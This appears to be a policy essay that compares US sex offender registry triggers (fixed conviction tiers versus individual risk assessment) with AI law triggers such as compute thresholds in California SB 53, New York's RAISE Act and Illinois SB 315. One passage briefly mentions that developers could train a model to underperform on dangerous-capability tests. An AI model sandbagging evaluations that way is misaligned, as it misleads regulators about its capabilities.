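# Fixed thresholds or assessed risk: what should trigger AI obligations, and what US offender registries show about covering too many

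## How registries and AI laws decide who is covered

A law that places extra duties on some people or companies needs a trigger, which is the fact or finding that makes those duties apply. Legislatures now have to choose one for advanced AI. A fixed trigger depends on a fact that is easy to check, such as how much computation a company used to build a model, but that fact may have little to do with how dangerous the model is. An assessed-risk trigger depends on an evaluation of the particular model's danger, which takes time and expertise and can be wrong.

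US states have faced the same choice between fixed thresholds and assessed risk in their sex offender registries for decades. In 1994 Congress required every state to keep a registry, and in 1996 it added public notification (Zgoba, Miner and colleagues, 2012, *A Multi-State Recidivism Study Using Static-99R and Static-2002 Risk Scores*). It let the states classify offenders themselves until 2006, when it passed national standards. By then some states attached the same duties to every conviction on a list, while others had officials judge how likely each person was to offend again. The comparison with AI is only about how these rules are structured and does not liken developers to offenders.

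### What registration requires

A person on a registry must tell the authorities where they live, work and study, usually for many years. The federal standard is the Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act (SORNA), part of the Adam Walsh Act of 2006. SORNA, in the U.S. Code's *Crime Control and Law Enforcement* title, requires registrants to supply their names and aliases, Social Security number, the address of every home, workplace and school, their licence plates and the itinerary of any trip abroad. The state adds a photograph, fingerprints and palm prints, a DNA sample and criminal history. Anyone who moves house or changes job, name or student status has three business days to report it in person.

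Even if nothing has changed, registrants must also appear in person every twelve, six or three months, depending on their tier, to verify their record and have a new photograph taken, according to the Department of Justice's *Registration FAQs*. Missing an appointment can be a crime. Each state must set a maximum prison term of more than one year for failing to comply, and a knowing failure can bring up to ten years in federal prison if there is federal jurisdiction, for instance because the person has travelled between states.

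Publicity is separate from reporting to the police. Zgoba and colleagues write that every state has had to post information about registrants on a public website since 2003, but states differ in how much they disclose and in whether officials also warn neighbours through flyers, visits or meetings. Bans on living near schools or parks are also separate. SORNA contains none, though state and local governments may pass their own. A legislature can therefore vary how long a person registers, how often they report and who is told, and the designs below do not all vary the same things.

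### One term for every listed conviction

Until 2021, California had the simplest design, in which an official needed only the section number of a conviction to know how long someone had to register. Under the California Penal Code's *Sex Offenders* chapter (2009), anyone convicted since 1 July 1944 of an offence on a long list had to register "for the rest of his or her life" while living, working or studying in the state. The list ran from murder in the course of a rape down to indecent exposure, and the term was the same for every offence.

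The duties varied a little in frequency. Most registrants updated their details once a year, within five working days of their birthday. People without a home had to re-register at least every 30 days, and people a court had found to be sexually violent predators had to verify their address at least every 90 days. A registrant could also obtain a certificate of rehabilitation and, if eligible, relief from registration. But the length of the term did not depend on the seriousness of the crime, the age of the offender or the years that had passed without another offence.

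California has since moved to three tiers. The California Penal Code's *Sex Offenders* chapter (2024) requires registration for at least 10 years, at least 20 years, or life. A listed misdemeanour once required lifetime registration but now ordinarily falls in the 10-year tier. The offence still decides most cases, but a person who scores "well above average risk" on the state's risk assessment instrument at release must register for life, whatever the offence's tier. A low score does not move a person to a lower tier.

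### Tiers that follow the offence

SORNA also uses three tiers, but it assigns them by conviction, without any such score. The same title of the U.S. Code defines a "sex offender" as an individual convicted of a sex offence. Tier III covers the most serious crimes, including aggravated sexual abuse, abusive sexual contact with a child under 13, and the kidnapping of a minor by someone other than a parent or guardian. Tier II covers a range of serious offences against minors, such as sex trafficking and the production or distribution of child pornography. Tier I covers everyone else. A sufficiently serious new offence also moves someone already in tier I to tier II, and someone already in tier II to tier III.

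The U.S. Code sets registration terms of 15 years for tier I, 25 years for tier II and life for tier III. A tier I registrant who keeps a clean record for ten years, which includes completing a certified treatment programme, can have the term cut by five years. A person who is in tier III because of a juvenile adjudication can leave the registry after 25 years with a clean record. Tier II registrants and people in tier III for crimes they committed as adults cannot get a reduction. These terms are minimums. Zgoba and colleagues note that a state may keep its own classification if its requirements for each person are at least as strict as those of the federal tier that person would fall into.

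The tiers rank people by their past crimes, not by how dangerous they are. Two people with the same conviction and the same record of registrable offences land in the same tier, even if one is 25 and has refused treatment and the other is 70 and has completed it. Zgoba and colleagues argue that the scheme still strongly implies that tier I registrants pose the lowest risk and tier III the highest, which their own data on reoffending did not support.

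A fixed trigger can also take some legal work to apply. State criminal codes do not match the federal one, so officials have to decide whether a state offence is "comparable to or more severe than" the federal offence that defines a tier. California's current law allows for the same difficulty by letting its Department of Justice place a person in a "tier-to-be-determined" category for up to 24 months while it decides. What the person did and how the law classifies it is still a much narrower question than whether the person is dangerous, and two competent lawyers with the same file should usually agree on the answer.

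### Tiers that follow an assessment

Minnesota, New Jersey and New York have officials assess each offender individually. Minnesota's procedure is the most detailed. *Predatory Offenders; Notice* (Minnesota Statutes, 2025) requires a committee to meet at least 90 days before a registrant leaves a state prison or treatment facility. Its members are the head of the facility or a delegate, a police officer, a treatment professional trained in assessing sex offenders, an experienced caseworker and someone who works with victims. The registrant may attend and speak.

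The committee scores offenders on a weighted list of risk factors. Some are fixed by the time of the hearing, such as the number of earlier victims and the length of the offending history. Others can change, including response to treatment, substance abuse, family support and the prospect of stable housing. Advanced age or a debilitating illness can count in the offender's favour. The score places the offender in level I, II or III, for a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. The offender may ask for a new assessment after three years and, if refused, again every two years. A corrections agent can request a review at any time if substantial evidence supports one.

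The level mainly determines who learns about the offender. At level I, the police may keep the information among law enforcement agencies, though they must tell adults in the offender's household and any victim who has asked. At level II, they may also inform schools, day-care centres and people they think the offender is likely to target. At level III, they must, with narrow exceptions, inform community members the offender is likely to encounter.

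The Minnesota Statutes' *Section 243.166* (2025) sets how long a person must register, regardless of their risk level. The period is ten years from first registration or until supervision ends, whichever is later. Registration is for life after a second registrable offence, certain grave offences, or civil commitment, a court order that sends a person to secure treatment. A level III offender can therefore finish registering after ten years while a level I offender with a graver conviction registers for life. Minnesota uses risk assessment to decide disclosure and fixed facts to decide the rest, with small exceptions such as more frequent address checks at level III.

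New Jersey similarly uses assessed risk to decide who is notified about a registrant. County prosecutors place each registrant in a low, moderate or high tier by weighing factors set out in statute and the attorney general's guidelines, according to a State of New Jersey brochure. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2023), low risk means notice to law enforcement agencies likely to encounter the person, moderate risk adds schools and religious and youth organisations, and high risk adds the public. Registration typically lasts for life, according to the Law Offices of Jonathan F. Marshall, a criminal defence firm in the state, but people can apply for removal after 15 years if they have a single qualifying conviction, no later crime and expert evidence of low risk. On this account, an assessment does not set the initial term, though it can help a person leave the registry later.

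In New York, the risk assessment does affect how long a person stays registered. Under a provision published by the New York State Senate, a board confidentially recommends one of three levels to the sentencing court, based on the risk of a repeat offence. Level 1 registrants stay on the registry for 20 years, and level 2 and level 3 registrants stay for life, according to the New York State Senate's *Duration of registration and verification* (2014). Level 2 registrants may seek relief from the duty to register. Level 3 registrants must also verify their address with the local police every 90 days. However, a person designated a sexual predator, a sexually violent offender or a predicate sex offender registers for life regardless of level.

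Zgoba and colleagues cite a survey in which 14% of states treated all registrants much alike, 18% did the same except for a special category for sexual predators, and 68% used two or more categories. Among the jurisdictions that drew distinctions, 70% considered the type of offence, 45% the number of convictions and 32% some form of risk assessment. These percentages overlap because many states combined criteria, so fewer states followed a single design than a three-way division suggests.

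### Getting in, and what follows

These laws are easier to compare if "who is covered" is split into two questions. The entry condition determines whether a regime covers a case, and the level of duty is how heavy the obligations then are. Under California's old rule, a listed conviction settled both. Under SORNA, a conviction meets the entry condition, and the details of that conviction, together with earlier ones, set the level of duty. Minnesota, New Jersey and New York use an assessment to set the level, but only after a case has met the entry condition.

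A supposedly risk-based system can still rely heavily on the criminal record to decide who is covered, as Minnesota's does. The state requires people to register if they were charged with a listed offence and convicted of either that offence or another arising from the same circumstances. Someone charged with felony criminal sexual conduct who pleads guilty to a lesser crime from the same events must therefore register. The committee cannot exempt that person because of a low score, or add someone it finds worrying who has no qualifying case. New York's board likewise reports to a sentencing court, so the person it assesses has already been convicted.

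Some exceptions to the much broader rule based on conviction depend on a court's judgement about the person. Minnesota registers people under certain civil commitment orders whether or not they were ever convicted, and it also registers some defendants who were acquitted because of mental illness and then committed. California's 2009 code had similar provisions for sexually violent predators and for defendants found not guilty by reason of insanity. It also let a judge order registration for an unlisted offence after finding that the person had acted out of sexual compulsion or for sexual gratification.

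This arrangement also has a practical reason, apart from any concern about fairness. Assessing everyone would be impossible, so there must be a trigger for assessment too. A past conviction provides one with almost no extra work, because the courts have already decided those cases.

### From arithmetic to danger

AI laws have no court records to rely on, as registries do, so legislators have mostly used training compute to decide who is covered. Developers train a model by running large amounts of text, images or other data through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. All of this is arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations involved. These are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication.

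A compute threshold is a legal line set at a total amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model, engineers often estimate this total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters comes to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP if it is trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 1.2 × 10^25 if it is trained on 20 trillion. A threshold of 10^25, a one followed by 25 zeros, would fall between the two.

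Laws that set a threshold for training compute use it as a stand-in for danger. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails in an important setting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes compute as a proxy for some mixture of greater capability, greater potential for misuse and greater harm downstream.

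A law can set its threshold at any point on that chain. A capability threshold depends on what testers can show a model can do, such as finding weaknesses in software. A risk threshold depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, given the model's capabilities, its safeguards and how people use it. Each step along the chain brings the trigger closer to the harm that worries the legislature, but makes the trigger harder to measure. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in what they can do, and two copies of one model can differ in risk if a company monitors the use of one while anyone can download and modify the other.

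The best-known thresholds are based on training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, though exceeding that figure only creates a presumption that a model is covered, and regulators can also consider other criteria. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a training cost of $100 million, and its successor, SB 53, returned to compute. Fixed thresholds are common in other fields. Bommasani and colleagues cite US banks, which face heightened supervision once they hold $250 billion in assets.

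The registry designs have fairly close counterparts among these options.

| Registry design | What sets the level of duty | Registry example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One term for all | Nothing beyond entry | California until 2021: life for every listed conviction | One compute line, with the same duties for every model above it |
| Tiers by offence | The conviction and earlier tier status | SORNA: 15 years, 25 years or life | Graded compute lines, for example light duties above 10^25 FLOP and heavier ones above 10^26 |
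| Tiers by assessment | An evaluation of the person | Minnesota, New Jersey, New York: low, moderate or high risk | Duties that follow an evaluation of the model |

Like SORNA's tiers, graded compute thresholds add levels without changing the type of criterion. A model moves up a level because its developer used more computation, and nobody has to test what the extra computation achieved.

Offender registries use a conviction as their entry condition. An AI law that bases duties on an evaluation also needs an entry condition, to determine which developers must test their models. If the law applies only to models that testers have found dangerous, a developer that never tests has no duties unless another rule requires it to test. Bommasani and colleagues reach a related view that if legislators use compute thresholds at all, the thresholds may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for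 finding developers that deserve a closer look.

### Covering too many and too few

Any trigger can be over-inclusive, covering cases that do not pose the danger the rule is aimed at, or under-inclusive, leaving out cases that do. Which cases count as errors depends on the rule's purpose. Registries officially exist to protect the public from future crimes, so a lifetime term for someone who will never offend again is over-inclusive. If their purpose were punishment, the same term might be harsh but would not be over-inclusive. Under California's former rule, someone whose only conviction was for indecent exposure at age 20 still had to report to the police at 70, unless they had won relief.

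Sex offender registries also miss a very large share of offenders. A New York study by Sandler, Freeman and Socia, cited by Zgoba and colleagues, found that first-time offenders, who would not have been on a registry, committed more than 95% of the sex offences identified over 21 years. Better tiers would not reduce this gap, because they sort only people who are already registered. A wider entry condition might, but it is hard to see what verifiable fact short of a conviction a state could fairly use.

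A single AI rule can cover too many companies and still miss important ones. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law covering AI developers above a certain number of employees could miss companies like DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer with a highly influential model, and bring in huge firms from other industries that are only trying the technology out. Changing the number would not help much, since a lower one would cover more small laboratories but also many more irrelevant businesses. Compute is a better measure than head count for this purpose, but a compute threshold still sets a sharp cutoff for a risk that varies by degree. Assessment can make both errors too. A committee can rate a man as low risk who goes on to offend, and testers can miss a capability that users later discover.

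The two fields also differ in ways that affect how far findings from one apply to the other. A conviction is a court's finding about a past act, while training compute measures an input, and a company can use a great deal of it without doing anything wrong. The United States has hundreds of thousands of registrants, whereas frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, are few enough that regulators could plausibly examine each one. Registration stigmatises people, and registrants surveyed in five states reported lost jobs, refused housing, threats and physical assaults. A company that has to file a safety report does not suffer these harms. Finally, a past conviction does not change, but developers can get the same capability from less compute as training methods improve, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will come to correspond to a different level of capability even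 if nobody amends the law.

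## The case for a fixed trigger

Supporters of fixed triggers argue mostly from how the law works in practice, and rarely claim that a conviction or a compute total is the best measure of danger. A defendant deciding whether to plead guilty, or a company planning a training run, can find out in advance whether the extra duties will apply. Officials can apply the trigger in minutes without hiring experts. Two people with the same conviction get the same answer, and outsiders can check it against a record. Because officials don't have to make a judgement about danger, lobbyists and frightened neighbours have little chance to influence the decision.

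### Conviction alone

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003), a man on Connecticut's sex offender registry said he was not dangerous and wanted a hearing to prove it. The state kept most people on the registry for ten years, and those convicted of sexually violent offences for life. Anyone could search the state's website by town or zip code and see registrants' names, addresses and photographs. The site's first page said that officials had not assessed anyone's risk of reoffending and had not found any registrant to be currently dangerous. A federal appeals court still ruled for Doe, reasoning that publication implied he was dangerous. It barred the state from publishing the registry without first giving registrants a chance to show that they were not dangerous.

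All nine justices voted to reverse. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that due process sometimes entitles a person to a hearing, but only to establish a fact that matters under the law in question. Connecticut's requirements depended on conviction alone, and Doe had already had the chance to contest his conviction with the protections of a criminal case. Even if he proved that he was harmless, the state would still publish his details, because it had decided to publish everyone's. A hearing would therefore be "a bootless exercise". Similarly, Justice Scalia wrote, a state that bars everyone under 16 from driving does not owe a 15-year-old the chance to prove that he drives safely.

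The choice of trigger therefore affects how much procedure a state owes. If Connecticut had published only the registrants who were currently dangerous, each registrant would have had a much stronger claim to a hearing on whether he was dangerous. Even then the claim would not have been certain, since the Court never decided whether publication took away a liberty that the Constitution protects. With a fixed trigger, the state relies only on the criminal case, which it would have held anyway. Under an AI law based on compute, a developer above the threshold likewise gains nothing by showing that its model is harmless, because its obligations depend on compute.

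Connecticut's system was not entirely uniform. Judges could exempt certain offenders, including some under 19 whose offence was sex with a minor aged 13 to 16, if they found that public safety did not require registration. Justice Souter, who agreed with the result, pointed out that these exemptions weakened the state's argument that courts could not tell which offenders warranted publicity. He also thought that someone just outside the exempt group might have a separate claim to equal treatment.

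Prosecutors also have discretion because they choose the charge, so two people who did the same thing can be convicted of different crimes. That choice carries even more weight in Minnesota, where a listed charge can trigger registration despite a plea to a lesser crime. A fixed trigger keeps discretion out of the registry office but not out of the earlier stages that produce the conviction.

### Categorical judgements, and how far they go

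Two sex offenders challenged Alaska's registry law in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Smith v. Doe* (2003). They had left prison in 1990, four years before the law passed, and argued that it punished them retroactively, which the Constitution forbids. One sign that it was punishment, they said, was that it covered every convicted sex offender regardless of future danger. Six justices upheld the law. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that a legislature could make "reasonable categorical judgments" that certain convictions should have certain regulatory consequences. He relied partly on an 1898 case about a ban on practising medicine after a felony conviction. The legislature could make that general rule even though some convicted doctors may well reform.

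Kennedy also had to explain an earlier decision, *Kansas v. Hendricks*, in which the Court had approved the indefinite confinement of some sex offenders after a finding about each individual. He wrote that "the magnitude of the restraint made individual assessment appropriate" there, whereas registration was a more minor condition. On this view, a lighter duty can have a cruder trigger. Dissenting justices disputed that registration was minor, but the principle does not depend on that, and writers on AI regulation have reached a very similar one.

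Neither decision shows that registering people by conviction is good policy. Kennedy wrote that the Court was not asking whether Alaska had made "the best choice possible", only whether its means were reasonable given its aims. That test is easy for a legislature to pass, and the challengers also needed "the clearest proof" to overcome the state's intention to create a civil scheme. In the Connecticut case, Doe had expressly dropped any argument that the rule itself was unconstitutional, so the Court ruled only on whether he was owed a hearing.

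A law can survive both kinds of challenge and still put heavy duties on people who pose little danger. Justice Ginsburg's dissent describes one of the Alaska plaintiffs, who had pleaded no contest to sexually abusing a minor. He completed treatment, remarried and started a business. A court later gave him custody of a minor daughter, after psychiatric evaluations found that his risk of reoffending was very low. Alaska still required him to report four times a year for life. Souter, who voted to uphold the law, thought it probably swept in "a significant number of people who pose no real threat". The majority answered that the risk of reoffending was "frightening and high". Later research can test that empirical claim, whereas a court that defers to a legislature does not.

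### Working out a model's compute

A developer can calculate training compute, the AI equivalent of the conviction, before it starts training. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

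6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is therefore above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below California's threshold of 10^26. Meta could have cut the training data by two thirds and stayed above the European threshold, and it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross the Californian one. An error of 20% in the estimate would not change which threshold the model exceeds.

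The total can also be calculated from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice, because chips seldom run at full speed. Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. An outsider can use these billing records to check a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or training data, which developers guard as trade secrets.

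Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. A developer can stay below a compute threshold by training with less compute, but with the same methods this produces a weaker model, which is roughly what the law is meant to achieve. If the trigger were a test score, a developer could lower the model's score while keeping most of its capability. Pistillo and colleagues make the same point about dangerous-capability tests, on which developers might train a model to underperform.

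Compute also tracks spending. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, which they considered optimistic, the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff and earlier experiments. University groups and most start-ups cannot spend that much, so a high threshold leaves them out without a separate exemption, at least until the price of computation falls.

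These advantages have limits. Pistillo and colleagues note that the industry has no standard method for measuring training compute, and that companies may account for it creatively or move training to places with weaker rules. Heim and Koessler are not very concerned about differences in method, because the compute used in developers' largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for the field as a whole, but less helpful to a developer whose estimate is 9.8 × 10^25 operations, since the choice of method could determine whether its model crosses a threshold of 10^26.

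### What California decided to count

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, settles part of the measurement problem by specifying which computing operations count toward its threshold. Under the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025), a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether on whole numbers or on decimals. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many tasks. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for answers that score well) or other material modification by the developer.

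A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much compute, so the duties can start before the model is finished. The developer must itself have used, or plan to use, that much compute, so a firm that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model appears to fall outside the definition.

Revenue then determines how much a developer must do. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's release date and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. A frontier developer counts as *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments for the public, and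 regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

Both of these triggers are fixed, and the second is not meant to measure danger. Two companies could train identical models and have different duties because one earned $600 million and the other $400 million. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law. So California knowingly accepted some under-inclusion in exchange for a light and predictable rule.

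Heim and Koessler recommend a narrower definition that counts only pre-training, the large initial run, because researchers have established the link between compute and performance for that stage. They found that later training usually added about 1% to the total. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was about 14%. Companies also fine-tune the same model many times, and recalculating the total for each version would be a nuisance.

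But those figures date from May 2024. That autumn, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, noted that OpenAI's o1 might mark a move away from training compute as the main source of capability. It suggested that legislators could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning, which California did. This broader count is harder to calculate, but developers cannot get under the threshold by moving work from the first stage of training to a later one.

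### How California can change the line

The legislature expected the definitions to become outdated, partly because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. It told the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether and how to update them. The department says the aim is for "frontier model" to cover models at the frontier of AI development and for "large frontier developer" to cover well-resourced companies. It must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government.

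It must also consider three properties of any new definition:

- how early people can tell whether it covers them, ideally before they begin to train or deploy a model;
- how simple it is to work out who is covered;
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The three statutory criteria amount to a summary of the case for fixed triggers. A definition based on what a model can do would do poorly on all three, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, the tests are complicated, and outsiders need the developer's cooperation to run them. None of the criteria covers how closely a definition tracks danger, although the department must also review evidence relevant to the purposes of the act, which include addressing catastrophic risk.

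California also limited who can change which developers the law covers. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), records that amendments addressed opponents' concerns by replacing this power with yearly recommendations from the department, which only the legislature can enact. The same amendments raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill's coverage. Developers gained certainty, since no single official can extend the law to them. But corrections are slower, because even a badly wrong number stays in force until the legislature changes it.

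### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act instead depended on what a developer had spent on compute. According to an article on JD Supra, a large developer was one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The act also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's output to get similar capabilities, if the compute cost more than $5 million.

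In March 2026 New York replaced these provisions with California's. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) match SB 53's almost word for word, including the 10^26 threshold, the counting of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the $500 million revenue test. Omitting a separate provision for distilled models makes the law simpler, but the old provision addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, because distillation can reproduce much of a large model's ability with far less training. From 2028 a new office in the Department of Financial Services will report each year and may recommend changes to the law.

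The amended act also makes it easy for most businesses that use AI to tell whether they are frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A bank whose chatbot runs on another developer's model can therefore tell that it is excluded without knowing anything about that model's risks.

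Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The engrossed version (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315 Engrossed*) has the same 10^26 definition and the same rule about later training. A developer can therefore do one calculation for all three states, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. Illinois also added a heavier duty by requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in January 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators had considered independent audits from 2030 but removed them from SB 53. The states now attach different duties to the same fixed trigger, so agreeing on which developers to cover does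 not settle how much to require of them.

### When a rule is worth its cost

*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, is the best-known version of the general argument about cost. A rule, in his sense, is settled before anyone acts, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much to be settled afterwards, when a court decides what was excessive. Rules take more work to write, because the lawmaker has to investigate the question in advance, but they are easier for courts to apply and make it easier for people to work out what the law requires of them. A rule therefore tends to be the better choice where the same question comes up often.

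The break-even point is the extra cost of writing the rule divided by the saving per case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good rule costs $5 million more to develop than a standard and saves $10,000 each time someone applies it. The rule pays for itself after 500 cases. Offender registries, with hundreds of thousands of registrants, are well past that point.

A fixed trigger looks much less promising for frontier AI. Pistillo and colleagues knew of no model above 10^26 when they wrote, though more than 200 had passed 10^23. Even after recent growth, frontier models are few enough for regulators to examine individually. A proper evaluation costs far more than $10,000, which lowers the break-even point, but skipping it also means losing information that a compute total does not provide. A compute threshold also needs regular revision, so the cost of writing the rule recurs. California's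 lawmakers, by contrast, could leave "murder in the course of a rape" on the list of registrable offences for decades without reconsidering it.

But the number of frontier models understates how many companies have to apply the rule, because every developer, and every company unsure whether it is one, needs to know whether the law covers it. If duties depended on danger alone, all of them would need some evaluation, or at least legal advice, to establish that they were exempt. The Transformer article argues that this would mean running thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no such risk, which large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. With a threshold of 10^26, nearly all of these developers can tell from their own budgets whether they are covered. Kaplow's argument therefore supports a fixed rule for deciding who is covered, but gives much less support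 to one for deciding what should happen to the few models covered.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only for the first of those purposes. They call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because compute correlates imperfectly with a model's prediction errors, as those errors do with capability and capability does with risk. The last correlation depends heavily on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack. They conclude that a compute threshold should be an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. The regulator or the developer would then evaluate those models, and the results would determine which safeguards to require.

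They also propose that the cruder the measure of risk, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the requirements it triggers should be. A compute total can justify requiring a developer to notify the government, run tests, or take some precautions that it may drop if they prove unnecessary. Kennedy gave a similar reason why Alaska could register people without assessing them but Kansas could not confine them without doing so. Heim and Koessler cite similar approaches already used by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment, and in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

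Pistillo and colleagues add a reason to filter by compute even when good tests exist. Evaluators can only test for capabilities they have thought of, while a compute threshold triggers scrutiny before anyone knows which of a model's abilities will be the problem. Larger models sometimes gain abilities that smaller ones lacked. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps arise because the scoring treats nearly right answers as wrong. This may not matter much to a safety regulator, because a nearly working cyberattack is also very different from a working one.

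The filter is known to miss some dangerous models. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to look for toxic molecules. It found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. Specialised models like this can need far less compute than a frontier language model. President Biden's executive order tried to address this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that this approach can do much, because outsiders may be unable to verify how much of the training data was biological, and the compute needed may fall too low for any threshold to be practical.

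California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the main objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and quantity of computation, or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Transformer replies that this is a false choice, because the threshold determines which models developers have to test, and the test results should determine any restrictions. The developer of a large, harmless model would then have to evaluate it and complete some paperwork, but could keep it on the market.

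That is a good answer to the objection that a fixed trigger covers too many companies, as long as the duties it triggers are little more than disclosure and testing. SB 53 mostly meets this condition, and the Illinois audit probably does too, since the auditor checks whether a company is complying with the law and does not restrict the model. The same answer would not have justified California's old registry, where a conviction alone imposed a lifetime duty without further inquiry.

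A compute filter deals less well with under-inclusion. Transformer concedes that testing every model might catch some dangerous ones that the filter misses. If a dangerous model falls below the compute threshold, nobody has a legal reason to look at it, and the second stage of testing never begins.

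## The case for assessed risk

Supporters of assessed-risk triggers object to compute thresholds and conviction-based registries for the same reason. They argue that if a duty exists to prevent harm, how demanding it is should depend on how likely and how severe that harm is. Compute and convictions are proxies for that risk, so rules based on them burden people who pose little danger and exempt others who pose a great deal.

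### How the argument reached AI law

In July 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

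Her group also published a shorter version for policymakers, Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which disputes two steps in the argument that more compute means more danger. The first is that more compute means more capability. Developers can get a better model from the same compute by removing duplicates from the training data, fine-tuning the model or letting it use software tools. The primer gives the example of Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but does worse than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion.

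That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it counts parameters rather than compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama 3 8B about 7 × 10^23. Llama 3 8B therefore outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, a much smaller gap than the more than twentyfold difference in size.

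The second link is between capability and risk. Cohere compares a language model that searches a historical archive with a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes, where an error could injure someone. On this view, measuring AI risk by compute is like measuring the risk of electricity by wattage, regardless of whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a dangling live wire. The primer argues that thresholds work well for low birth weight because birth weight has a clear and direct relationship to the harm.

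The primer suggests that governments supplement compute with other criteria, such as where a company deploys a model and how many people the model may affect. It also suggests thresholds that change as the field advances, such as one covering models that score in the top percentiles on a regularly updated set of tests.

The argument reached a much wider audience in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk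 environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

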